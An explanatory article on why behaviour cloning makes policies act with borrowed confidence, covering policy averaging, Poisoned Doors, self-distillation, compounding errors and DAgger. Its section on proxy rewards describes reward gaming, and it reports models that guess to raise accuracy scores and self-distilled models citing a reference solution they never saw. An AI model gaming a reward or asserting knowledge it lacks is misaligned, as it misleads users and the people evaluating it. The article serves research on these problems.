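# Why behaviour cloning produces miscalibrated policies, and what reinforcement learning with a penalty toward human behaviour can repair

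## Cloning, reinforcement learning and calibration

Behaviour cloning trains a computer program to act by copying recorded decisions, usually human ones. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, credit the method to Pomerleau's 1989 work. It is now the usual first step in turning a raw language model into an assistant. A known weakness is that the program can copy a person's confidence without having the knowledge that justified it. The common next step is reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher, often with a penalty for departing from the human behaviour it started with. Researchers disagree about how much of the weakness reinforcement learning repairs and whether it introduces a worse one.

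### Learning from demonstrations

A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. A demonstration records a situation and what the demonstrator did in it. The demonstrator is typically a human expert, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a large, well-behaved language model sometimes writes the "expert" answers.

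*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) points out that the recordings give the learner only the action the expert chose, not the odds the expert would have given the alternatives. If a driver turned right at a crossroads, the log records "right" whether the choice was obvious or nearly even.

Cloning adjusts the policy π so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible. Written out, it maximises

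E[log π(a | s)],

the average, over all recorded pairs of situation s and action a, of the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to that action. The result is the clone. Suppose a worker at a help desk, faced with the same kind of request again and again, answers straight away nine times in ten and asks a question back the tenth time. A policy that gives these two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 earns 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325 per record. An even split earns −0.693. A policy that answers 99 times in 100 earns −0.470, because the logarithm punishes it heavily for the one action in ten that it almost rules out. The best possible score falls exactly on the worker's own frequencies. So a large enough pile of records does recover the odds that each single record leaves out.

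Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is a form of behaviour cloning. The trainer collects prompts with good responses and raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in those responses. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the model as the policy.

### Learning from reward

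Cloning is a form of offline training, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting. In online training, the policy learns from its own actions and their consequences. Training methods also differ in the signal they use. Imitation uses what a demonstrator did, while reinforcement learning uses a reward, a number that measures how well things went, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

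Whether a method learns from rewards is separate from whether it learns online, though people often confuse the two. Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards but learns from old recordings. Some imitation methods are online. In generative adversarial imitation learning, for example, the learner acts while a second network tries to tell its behaviour from the expert's. The comparison that matters most for calibration is between cloning and online reinforcement learning. These methods differ in both respects, so when their results differ, a further experiment is needed to identify which difference was responsible.

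Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning are closely related. Policy gradient methods, a standard form of reinforcement learning, raise or lower the log-probability of each action in proportion to how much better or worse than expected it turned out. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* treats cloning as the special case in which the actions come from a fixed dataset and all count as equally good. A clone therefore gets no signal about which recorded actions were wise, or about any action outside the dataset.

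*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training language models, says that imitation can teach anything a person can demonstrate but nothing a person can only judge, and that a clone can at best become as good as its demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis broadly agree about this ceiling, though they include some methods that exceed it by adding other techniques. They also stress imitation's advantages, chiefly that it learns much faster than a program that must discover everything over thousands or millions of trials. The difference between demonstrating and judging matters for calibration. Anyone with the answer key can mark a confident answer wrong, but demonstrating the right amount of doubt for a particular model is much harder, because the demonstrator would have to know what that model has learned.

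In practice, developers use both methods. In the standard sequence for language models, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, developers first clone from demonstrations, then train a reward model (a second network that predicts which of two responses people prefer), and finally run reinforcement learning on its scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the clone. They report that models trained only on demonstrations generally do worse than models that go through all the stages. They think this is partly because reinforcement learning can find good responses that the demonstrations never contained. Cost is also a factor, because a written demonstration is typically more expensive to collect than a preference between two answers.

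### Measuring how far apart two policies are

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)],

with the sum running over the actions. It is zero when P and Q agree and grows as P puts weight on actions to which Q gives little.

Let P be the help-desk worker's probabilities, 0.9 for answering and 0.1 for asking, and let Q be the even split. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368. This matches the gap between the two scores worked out earlier, −0.325 and −0.693, because choosing the clone that gives the demonstrations the highest average log-probability is the same problem as choosing the clone with the smallest KL divergence from the demonstrator, as Zeng and colleagues show.

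Swapping P and Q in the example gives a KL divergence of about 0.511 instead of 0.368. This is why Lambert warns, in *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on training language models, that what people casually call "KL distance" is not a true metric. The order matters because the average is taken over the first distribution. Cloning averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it penalizes the clone for giving too little probability to something the demonstrator does. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the new policy's actions, so it penalizes that policy for doing things that the base policy (the policy it started from) would rarely do.

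### Rewards that miss their purpose

The score used in training is a proxy reward. The true reward is the outcome the designers want, which they can seldom write down. Goodharting, or reward gaming, means raising the proxy in ways that don't raise the true reward and may lower it. Goodharting is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

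Most tests of language models score accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a one-in-five chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy, although OpenAI's own stated ranking places abstaining above answering wrongly. Here accuracy was used to compare finished models, but using it as a training reward would encourage guessing even more strongly.

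### What it means to be calibrated

The word "calibrated" has at least three uses in this literature, and a model can satisfy one of them while failing another.

The oldest sense is predictive calibration, in which a model's probabilities match how often the predicted thing occurs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with a weather forecaster: among all the days with a 30 per cent forecast, it should rain on about 30 per cent. A forecaster can meet this standard without distinguishing one day from another, by forecasting 30 per cent every day in a town where it rains on three days in ten. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses a stricter version for language models, which requires the KL divergence between the model's distribution over outputs and that of the data to be close to zero. By that standard, cloning is a kind of calibration training,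 since it minimises that divergence. But cloning trains the model to predict what the demonstrator will do or say, regardless of whether the demonstrator's words would be true if the clone said them.

The second use concerns confidence stated in words, such as a model replying "90 per cent" when a user asks how sure it is. That reply is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes the model as having learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. Measurements support at least part of this. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in a separate step. Only afterwards did he tell each model that it could either commit its answer to an imaginary user or reply that it did not know.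 For four models and two question sets, he compared the stated ratings with the probabilities the models had given to the answer options, measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The option probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and the stated ratings between 0.51 and 0.68.

The ratings did better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer, so they carry some information, but they mostly reflect readiness to commit. An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between the two signals, and using both predicted abstention better than using either alone. None of these models was a pure clone, so the figures don't establish what cloning alone produces, but they do show that measuring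 one kind of confidence is no substitute for measuring the other.

The third use of "calibration" concerns conduct. A policy is behaviourally calibrated when its chance of being right justifies its choice to assert, ask, check or abstain. Kalai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term for a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t. They suggest telling the model that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, a mistake loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above three quarters. Wu, Liu and colleagues turn this into two checks in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Among the questions the model answers, the share it gets right should be above t. Among those it declines, the share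 it would have got right should be below t, which detects a model that avoids mistakes by refusing everything.

Knowledge does not guarantee this kind of behaviour. In Kumaran's experiment, the four models answered between 54 and 65 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but they later withdrew anywhere from 9 to 72 per cent of their answers. All four withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, sometimes by only a few percentage points.

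### A perfect prediction that makes a bad action

Suppose a clerk at a parcel company tells customers where their parcels are. Half the parcels are at the north depot and half at the south, and the clerk has a screen that shows where each one is. The clerk therefore always answers "north" or "south" correctly, and never says "let me check". The company then trains a clone on the saved conversations, which don't include what the screen showed.

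A customer's message doesn't indicate the depot, so the best clone gives 0.5 to "north", 0.5 to "south" and nothing to "let me check". As a prediction of the clerk from the messages alone, this cannot be improved. The KL divergence is zero, and when the clone puts 50 per cent on "north", the clerk does say "north" half the time. But when the clone answers customers, it picks a depot at random, states it as flatly as the clerk would, and is wrong half the time. With a threshold of 0.75, it fails the first of Wu and colleagues' checks. More recordings of the same kind would not help. Training also discourages the clone from saying "let me check", because moving a tenth of its probability to that answer would lower its score from ln 0.5 to ln 0.45, or from −0.693 to −0.799.

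In December 2021, Leo Gao published a short post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He argued that a clone acts with the confidence of someone who has information it lacks, and asked whether reinforcement learning could correct this without allowing Goodharting.

Three separate problems can arise. First, the demonstrator may know things the clone doesn't, as the clerk does, or the clone may know more than the demonstrator and ask questions it has no need to ask. Second, the clone's own actions create new situations, such as a customer who has just driven to the wrong depot, and its errors can compound there because the recordings contain nothing similar. Giving the clone the clerk's screen would fix the first problem but do little for the second. Third, if the company uses reinforcement learning to fix either problem, it needs a reward,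 perhaps the customers' ratings at the end of each chat. Customers may well give a prompt and confident "north" five stars before they find out whether it is correct.

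## The view that a clone copies confidence without the knowledge behind it

Gao's argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* starts from the observation that people seldom ask about things they already know. Suppose the human knows a fact that the recordings leave out, such as the depot where a parcel is waiting. The recordings show the human rarely asking about this fact and usually acting on it, so the clone learns to ask just as rarely. The rest of the time, it has to act without knowing the fact on which the right action depends.

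Without h, the best prediction of the human's action x is

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h),

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. In words: take the human's behaviour for each value, and weight it by how likely that value is. There is a second way to draw an action with exactly these probabilities. Pick a value of h at random according to P(h), then do what the human would do after seeing that value. Nobody watching the actions could tell the two procedures apart. The clone therefore behaves like someone who guesses a fact and then acts as if they had looked it up. The network need not contain a separate guessing step, since the equivalence concerns only the actions that come out.

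*Against mimicry*, an older Arbital essay about programs that copy their user, considers the objection that the human has information the program lacks. It concludes that this objection does not look very serious, because the program can treat the missing information as part of the prediction problem. This is right about prediction, but Gao's complaint is that treating it this way leads the program to guess.

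### A fact with four possible values

Suppose h has four equally likely values and the human always knows its value. The human gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time and, out of habit or caution, asks the other 5 per cent. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −2. Asking scores 0.9, because it leads to the right answer but takes a little time.

| Policy | Asks | Answers rightly | Answers wrongly | Average score |
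|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human who knows h | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.995 |
| Clone of that human | 5% | 23.75% | 71.25% | about −1.14 |
| Always ask | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.9 |

The clone asks exactly as often as the human, and when it answers, it picks each of the four answers equally often. With these scores, answering beats asking only if the chance of being right exceeds about 97 per cent. The clone answers as often as the human, who is certain of the answer, even though its own chance of being right is only one in four.

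Always taking the clone's most probable action lowers the average slightly, to −1.25, because each answer is more probable than the question and so the policy never asks. Sampling from the clone loses accuracy when the values are not equally likely. If one value has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, always answering with the likely one would be right 70 per cent of the time, but the clone is right only 52 per cent of the time because it gives each answer in proportion to its probability.

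Oddly, this means a less informed human would have made a better demonstrator. Someone who didn't know h and acted sensibly would ask every time, and their clone would do the same and score 0.9.

### When the model knows more, or calculates worse

The opposite mismatch can also occur, when the model's knowledge includes h and the human's did not. The clone still imitates the human's asking and does not use its extra knowledge, so its decision is no better than the human's. In the example, it would score 0.9 when it could have scored 1. Gao considers this less dangerous than overconfidence, though it wastes resources and may lead people to underrate the model. A single clone can have both faults if its demonstrator had more knowledge than the model on one subject and less on another.

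A human's habits can be wrong for a clone even when the clone has all the information the human had. Gao imagines a human and a model who see the same sum and can both use a calculator for a small penalty, but who differ in mental arithmetic. With the scores above, suppose that using the calculator scores 0.9. A bookkeeper who is right 99 per cent of the time without it averages 0.97 by working in her head, so she seldom uses the calculator. A clone that copies her but is right only 60 per cent of the time in its head averages −0.2 when it does the same, far less than it would score with the calculator.

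Gao thinks it is impractical to supply the missing information by putting everything the human knew into the clone's input, because so much of what people know in a conversation goes unstated. He worries most about what happens when the designers forget something. The clone's answer then has the same form and tone as the human's, so nothing in it shows that information was missing.

The training figures don't clearly reveal the problem either. In the four-value example, the clone's average log-probability settles at about −1.52 per record, while a copy given h would reach about −0.20. The developer sees only the −1.52, which would be the same if the human really had picked among the four answers at random. The clone's probabilities hint at the problem because they are spread over four answers, but they would spread the same way over four greetings that the human used interchangeably, where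 asking a question would be pointless. Distinguishing ignorance from indifference requires some knowledge of which answers are true.

Gao held that this fault was already present in GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models at the time, which were known to invent facts. He expected it to persist even in superhuman models, because the cloning objective does not reward a model for matching its confidence to its own knowledge.

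### Policy averaging

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved the central step of this argument for agents that learn from a better-informed teacher. The "imitation gap" is their term for the difference between the teacher's policy and the best possible copy of it.

Let s be the full state of the world and let o = f(s) be the part of it that the student sees. The teacher acts on s, with probabilities π_T(a | s). The student acts on o alone, with probabilities π(a | o), and training minimises the cross-entropy

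−E[Σ π_T(a | s) log π(a | o)],

where the sum runs over actions and the expectation over states. The proposition says that the best student is

π*(a | o) = E[π_T(a | s) | f(s) = o].

In each situation, the student plays the average of what the teacher does in all the states that look the same to the student.

To prove this, we group the states by what the student sees. Within a group the student cannot vary its behaviour, so log π(a | o) is constant for each action and comes outside the average over states. This leaves the cross-entropy between the teacher's average behaviour in that group and the student's behaviour. By Gibbs' inequality, the cross-entropy is smallest when the student's behaviour equals that average. The student can match the average separately for every o, so doing this minimises the total loss. For the four-value fact, the formula gives 5 per cent for asking and 23.75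 per cent for each answer.

The proof assumes that the student can use any rule that depends only on o, that it reaches the exact optimum, and that it averages over the true distribution of states, which is equivalent to having infinitely many recordings. The gap remains even under these assumptions, so a larger network or more of the same data cannot remove it.

The direction of the KL divergence matters. Suppose that training averaged over the student's actions instead of the teacher's, and compared the student separately with the human's full probabilities for each value of h. A human who knows h and never answers wrongly gives zero probability to the three wrong answers, so any answer the student might give incurs an infinite penalty for some values of h. Asking is the only action the human sometimes takes for every value of h, so the best student would always ask. Ordinary recordings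 don't allow this calculation, because they contain neither h nor the human's probabilities, but it shows that the averaging results from a particular loss and not from imitation in general.

The gap also requires a teacher whose actions depend on the hidden information. According to *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), the gap vanishes if, given what the student sees, the rest of the teacher's view makes no difference to the teacher's action. If two states look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the smallest achievable imitation loss stays above zero. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the 2026 work on language models, offers a practical test in which hidden information is safe when the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives in use. Its example is a driving system whose teacher sees an exact layout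 of the scene while the student sees only camera images. The student can copy the teacher because it can recover the layout from the images.

The average is a bad policy only if the clone could do something better without knowing the hidden fact, such as asking. If every available action were a guess, the clone would lose only by sampling a guess instead of choosing the most likely option.

Gao's argument applies to more cases than the proposition does. When the model knows more than the human, a perfect copy is possible, so there is no imitation gap, but the copy still asks needless questions. In the calculator case, no information is hidden, and an ideal student could match the bookkeeper exactly. In all three cases, the model is trained to reproduce behaviour that suited someone else.

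### Poisoned Doors

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the damage with a task called Poisoned Doors. An agent faces N doors, with N at least 3. The first door opens only with a code of length M, which the agent doesn't know and which never changes between rounds. The right code gives a reward of 1, and a wrong code gives 0. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen at random each round, gives a reward of 2, and the rest each give −2.

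The teacher knows which door hides the 2 and opens it immediately. A clone sees only that the teacher opens doors 2 to N equally often, so it picks one of them at random. It finds the prize with probability 1/(N − 1) and a poisoned door with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1), for an expected return of

[2 − 2(N − 2)]/(N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1).

With three doors this is zero, with four it is about −0.67, and it approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. The best policy for an agent without the teacher's knowledge is to learn the code and earn 1 every time, but the teacher never opens that door.

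Weihs and colleagues argue that starting reinforcement learning from the clone is strictly worse here than starting it from scratch. The clone gives the locked door zero probability, so it must first unlearn what it copied and then find the right code by chance, which is practically impossible when the code is long. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the policy sometimes takes. In the four-value example, the clone still asks one time in twenty, so it would soon learn that asking is worthwhile. The parcel company's clone copied a clerk who never said "let me check", so reinforcement learning would have no such response to strengthen.

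Their experiment used four doors and a ten-symbol code with three choices per symbol, which makes 59,049 possible codes. Imitation alone scored −0.59, near the predicted −0.67. Combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning, run in sequence or side by side, reached −0.17. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the return for going to the locked door and failing to open it. It beat the combinations but didn't find the code either. Only ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues propose, reached 1. It trains an auxiliary copy of the teacher using only the student's view, imitates where that copy can reproduce the teacher's action, and relies on reward elsewhere. That copy can learn the code, which is fixed, but can't predict which door the teacher will choose.

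Weihs and colleagues designed Poisoned Doors to expose the imitation gap, so it shows what can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. In another of their tasks, crossing a grid with rivers of lava, reinforcement learning alone scored 0, imitation 0.88 and the combinations 0.94 out of 1, so cloning first was clearly the better choice there. They also say the gap helps explain why further reinforcement learning often improves an imitator so much.

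A variant of the lava task is closer to Gao's worry about questions. The grid is dark, and the student can switch on a light that then stays on. The teacher follows the shortest path whether or not the light is on, so it never touches the switch. Imitation, reinforcement learning and the combinations all scored 0, and ADVISOR scored 0.8. Using the switch is like asking a question, because it gives an uninformed agent information that the teacher already has, so the teacher has no reason to demonstrate it. Mammadov and colleagues use a similar task, in which the student sees only the three squares in front of it and has to turn around to look at the others. The teacher sees every neighbouring square, so it never needs to turn around to look.

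Hidden information can produce dithering as well as bold error. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only a short distance. A teacher who knows where the goal is walks straight to it. If the student learns from the teacher's advice at positions that give no hint of the goal's side, it steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. Take a corridor that runs ten steps each way and an agent that sees one step ahead. The clone needs 91 steps on average, while an agent that picks a direction and turns back if it is wrong needs 19. (Had the student learned only from the teacher's own straight walks, it could take its first random step as evidence about the goal. That error, self-delusion, arises only over several steps.)

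Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, training 25 clones for each combination of student and teacher sight ranges. The clones did almost as well as possible when the two ranges were equal, and much worse when the teacher saw even a little further than the student. The largest gaps in range did not always produce the worst clones, so the relation is less regular than the simple theory suggests.

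The effect also appeared in more realistic simulations. In one task, an agent with a camera had to find a named kind of object in a furnished home, and the teacher it could imitate knew the shortest path. Reinforcement learning alone succeeded in 31.6 per cent of trials, imitation alone in 13.6 per cent, and a simple sum of the two objectives in 19.8 per cent. When the agent always knew the direction and distance of its goal, all three methods succeeded in between 76 and 79 per cent of trials. One would expect this pattern if the hidden location of the object caused most of the harm.

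These are mostly navigation tasks, but *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) reports something similar in assigning patients to physicians as new patients keep arriving. Policies copied from computed experts that had to plan for a range of possible arrivals consistently did better than policies copied from experts that were given the actual arrivals in advance.

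### Teachers that see the solution

In 2026 the same structure appeared in a method for training language models called on-policy self-distillation. One model serves as both teacher and student. The student receives a mathematics problem and writes an attempt. The teacher receives the same problem with a worked solution, and gives probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

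Unlike behaviour cloning, this training is online, so unfamiliar situations are a less likely explanation for a failure. The hidden information remains.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that the training loss splits into two parts:

loss = D(average teacher ‖ student) + I(next token; solution | problem and text so far).

The first part is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher's average over the solutions the teacher might have seen, and training can reduce it to zero. The second part is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the solution helps predict the teacher's next token beyond what the student can already see. It depends only on the teacher, so no change to the student can reduce it. For the four-value fact it equals 0.95 ln 4, or about 1.32, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of −0.20 and −1.52 above.

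*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) and *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) derive the same averaged optimum and the same leftover loss. Their shared result is policy averaging in new notation. Robert and Qader remark that work on self-distillation has largely rediscovered the vocabulary of older robotics research without adopting its results.

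Feng and colleagues add that training still aims at the teacher's average even when the student's network is too limited to reach it. This bears on the calculator case because limited ability makes the copy less accurate but doesn't move the target toward behaviour that would suit a weaker student.

Hossain and colleagues show that the averaged student's probabilities are at least as spread out as the teacher's are on average. The student can still sound overconfident, because each informed teacher is sure of a different continuation, and the average is spread over several continuations that all sound as if the writer knows. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a model's reasoning contained an average of 182.5 words such as "wait" and "maybe" per response, but only 8.8 when the model could see the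 full solution. A student that imitates responses written with the solution in view also learns to leave out the doubt.

Yang and colleagues report that their trained models literally acted on knowledge they didn't have, referring to a "reference solution" that nobody had shown them. In one response, the model worked out an answer, mentioned that the reference solution was different, and rechecked its calculation. These references grew steadily more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The divergence between teacher and student kept falling with a larger teacher that saw only the problem, but dropped briefly and then stalled with the teacher that saw the solution.

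The theorem alone doesn't predict the decline, because a term that no student can change has no effect on the average training update. Yang and colleagues point out that the student trains on particular solutions, and each one moves it toward that solution's details. They argue that these updates don't fully cancel, and that the student gradually stores associations between problems and solutions it cannot see.

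Feng and colleagues also prove that a student may learn nothing from a well-informed teacher. For any response length T of at least two tokens, there is a task on which the teacher always succeeds, the student succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), and perfect distillation leaves the student unchanged. Suppose, for example, that a response is a string of heads and tails, and is correct only if it is all heads or all tails. When T is 10, a student that flips fair coins succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. A teacher who has seen one hidden coin, and always writes down its value, never fails. But averaged over the hidden coin, the teacher's advice at every step is half heads and half tails, which is what the student was already doing. They also prove that any improvement that remains after averaging over the hidden information does reach the student's target, so a clone can learn whatever the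 informed demonstrator does well regardless of h.

Mathematics is an unusual test of this idea because the answer follows from the problem. A strong enough student could work it out, and would then lack only the knowledge of which of several valid routes the worked solution takes. That makes the student more like the calculator case than the parcel clerk's clone, which couldn't work out which depot a parcel is in however capable it became. The measurements fit this reading. Hossain and colleagues cut off the student's failed attempts partway and let the model continue. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time when it could see the solution and 37 per cent when it couldn't. With 4 billion parameters, the figures were 67 and 50 per cent. So the advantage the teacher gets from seeing the solution shrinks as the student becomes more capable.

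The practical method departs from the idealised loss that the theorems describe. Hossain and colleagues found that the usual cap on each token's contribution removes at least 94 per cent of the positive part of the divergence. In the smaller model, they traced 55 per cent of the difference between teacher and student to the prompt format that switches on extended reasoning, and only about 30 per cent to the content of the solution.

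*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. On problems the models had failed in all 12 attempts, seeing the solution raised the teacher's accuracy from under 3 per cent to between 41 and 64 per cent. But students gained most from teachers that reasoned at length when the students did not, and withholding the solution from those teachers often did no harm. In the two larger of three model sizes, students whose teachers lacked the solution scored about 15 and 9 percentage points higher than students whose teachers had it, when both were tested without extended reasoning. The teacher's knowledge mostly failed to reach the student, as we would expect from policy averaging. However, the teachers differed from their students in more than knowledge, so we cannot attribute a change in a student's accuracy to hidden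 information until someone repeats the training without that information.

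## The view that the fault is training without acting

Gao's argument applies to a clone's first action. Another view, mostly from robotics, is that the trouble arises later, for example when the customer returns from the wrong depot. On this view the basic fault is offline training, because the clone learned from situations that the clerk's actions produced but has to work in situations that its own actions produce.

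A second problem is that the clone bases each action on a history that includes its own earlier actions, which it treats as if the demonstrator had chosen them.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a clone's total loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's error rate, meaning how often it acts differently from the demonstrator in the situations the demonstrator meets.

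Imagine the clone and the demonstrator starting from the same place with the same luck. Until the clone first deviates, the two are in identical situations, so the chance that the first deviation comes at a given step is at most the clone's error rate at that step. Adding these chances over all T steps, the clone deviates at some point with probability at most Tε. After that there is no guarantee at all, and every remaining step may cost up to 1 more than it would have cost the demonstrator. Each of the T steps therefore has an expected extra cost of at most Tε, which gives

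J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost.

On a task of 100 steps, a clone with an error rate of one in a thousand would lose 0.1 steps on average if each mistake spoiled only its own step, and about 4.9 if the first mistake spoiled everything from then on. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 but raises the second to about 18.8, nearly four times as much. The bound gives 10 and 40, about twice the losses in the second case, but those losses do grow almost as fast as the bound.

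Errors can multiply even in a very simple task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for a program that continues a sequence of two alternating symbols. In training, the program sees the correct previous symbol. In use, it sees its own last prediction, so one mistake puts it out of step until a second mistake puts it back. With a training error rate of 1 per cent, it gets about 29 of 100 symbols wrong in use, while the training rate would suggest one.

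Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal this, since those recordings also come from the demonstrator. Training on more recordings may not help either. Ross and colleagues used a human driver's laps to train a program to steer a kart in a racing game whose track floats in space. Additional laps didn't reduce how often the clone fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its clone often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner was never in.

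Compounding errors do more damage when the next situation depends more on the last action. In a third test, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. It got 83.6 per cent of characters right with ordinary training and 85.5 per cent with the method described below. The program's earlier guesses don't change the image of the next letter, so one error does little to cause another.

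T²ε is also a worst case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) treats polynomial growth of this kind as fairly benign, but it limits this milder result to discrete actions and concentrates on continuous ones, such as steering angles. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether cloning deserves its reputation for quadratic growth.

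### Asking about the clone's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows.

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train a clone on the recordings.
2. Let the clone act, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations, and add the answers to the recordings.
4. Train a new policy on everything collected so far, then return to step 2.

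After enough rounds, the designers keep whichever policy performs best in validation. They may also let the demonstrator take some turns in early rounds, because a poor clone spends much of its time in situations a better one would never reach.

To see why this helps, consider a policy that acts for the first t steps and then hands over to the demonstrator. Letting it act for one step more changes the expected cost only if it does something different from the demonstrator at that step. Let u be the most that a single deviation can cost when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Now let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. Moving the handover one step at a time from the start of the task to the end gives

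J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε.

If the demonstrator can undo any mistake within about three steps, u is about 3, and the policy in the earlier example, with 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, loses at most about 0.3 steps. DAgger teaches the policy to recover from mistakes, so it can help only where recovery is possible. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

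The two bounds use ε for different error rates. In the clone's bound, ε is the clone's error on the demonstrator's situations. In DAgger's, it depends on how well the best available policy could match the demonstrator across all the situations visited during training, some of which may be much harder. For the parcel company, DAgger's ε is one half on the customer's first message, however many rounds the company runs, because the clone still can't see the clerk's screen.

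After 15 training rounds of about one lap each, DAgger's policy in the kart game never fell off the track. The policy from an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes old and new policies at random, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's policy travelled about 3,000 units through stages that averaged roughly 4,250, and it learned to free the character from obstacles. The planner in that game had access to the program's internal state, so the learner also lacked information that the planner had, but DAgger still improved on cloning.

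### Language models that act over many turns

The same question arises for language models, which now work as agents over dozens of turns. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the drift directly in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two models that others had cloned from it on ten software problems. They converted the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers and measured the distance between the clones' histories and Claude's, compared as distributions. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising more slowly after that. Random subsets of Claude's own histories stayed close together throughout. The measure picks up differences of style as well as mistakes, so it shows that the clones drift from Claude's histories but not how many failures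 result.

They then let a student model start each task and had the expert take over at a random turn between 0 and 30. They trained only on the expert's part of attempts that ended with the software passing its tests. A model trained on 961 of these attempts and 961 ordinary expert ones solved 23 more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults, than a model trained on 2,000 ordinary ones. Training the same student only on its own successful attempts made it considerably worse. So acting alone is not enough here, and the student also needs to see what a better agent does next.

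*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher's share shrinks as training goes on. The teacher also gives an answer at every turn, whichever of them acts. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 22.9 per cent of the SWE-bench problems after cloning and 27.3 per cent after this training. For a student with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 23.4 and 29.8 per cent.

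Their most direct evidence on distribution shift is the KL divergence of the 4-billion-parameter student from its teacher, measured in situations the student had reached itself. Under cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126, so further training on the teacher's recordings made the student less like the teacher in those situations. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

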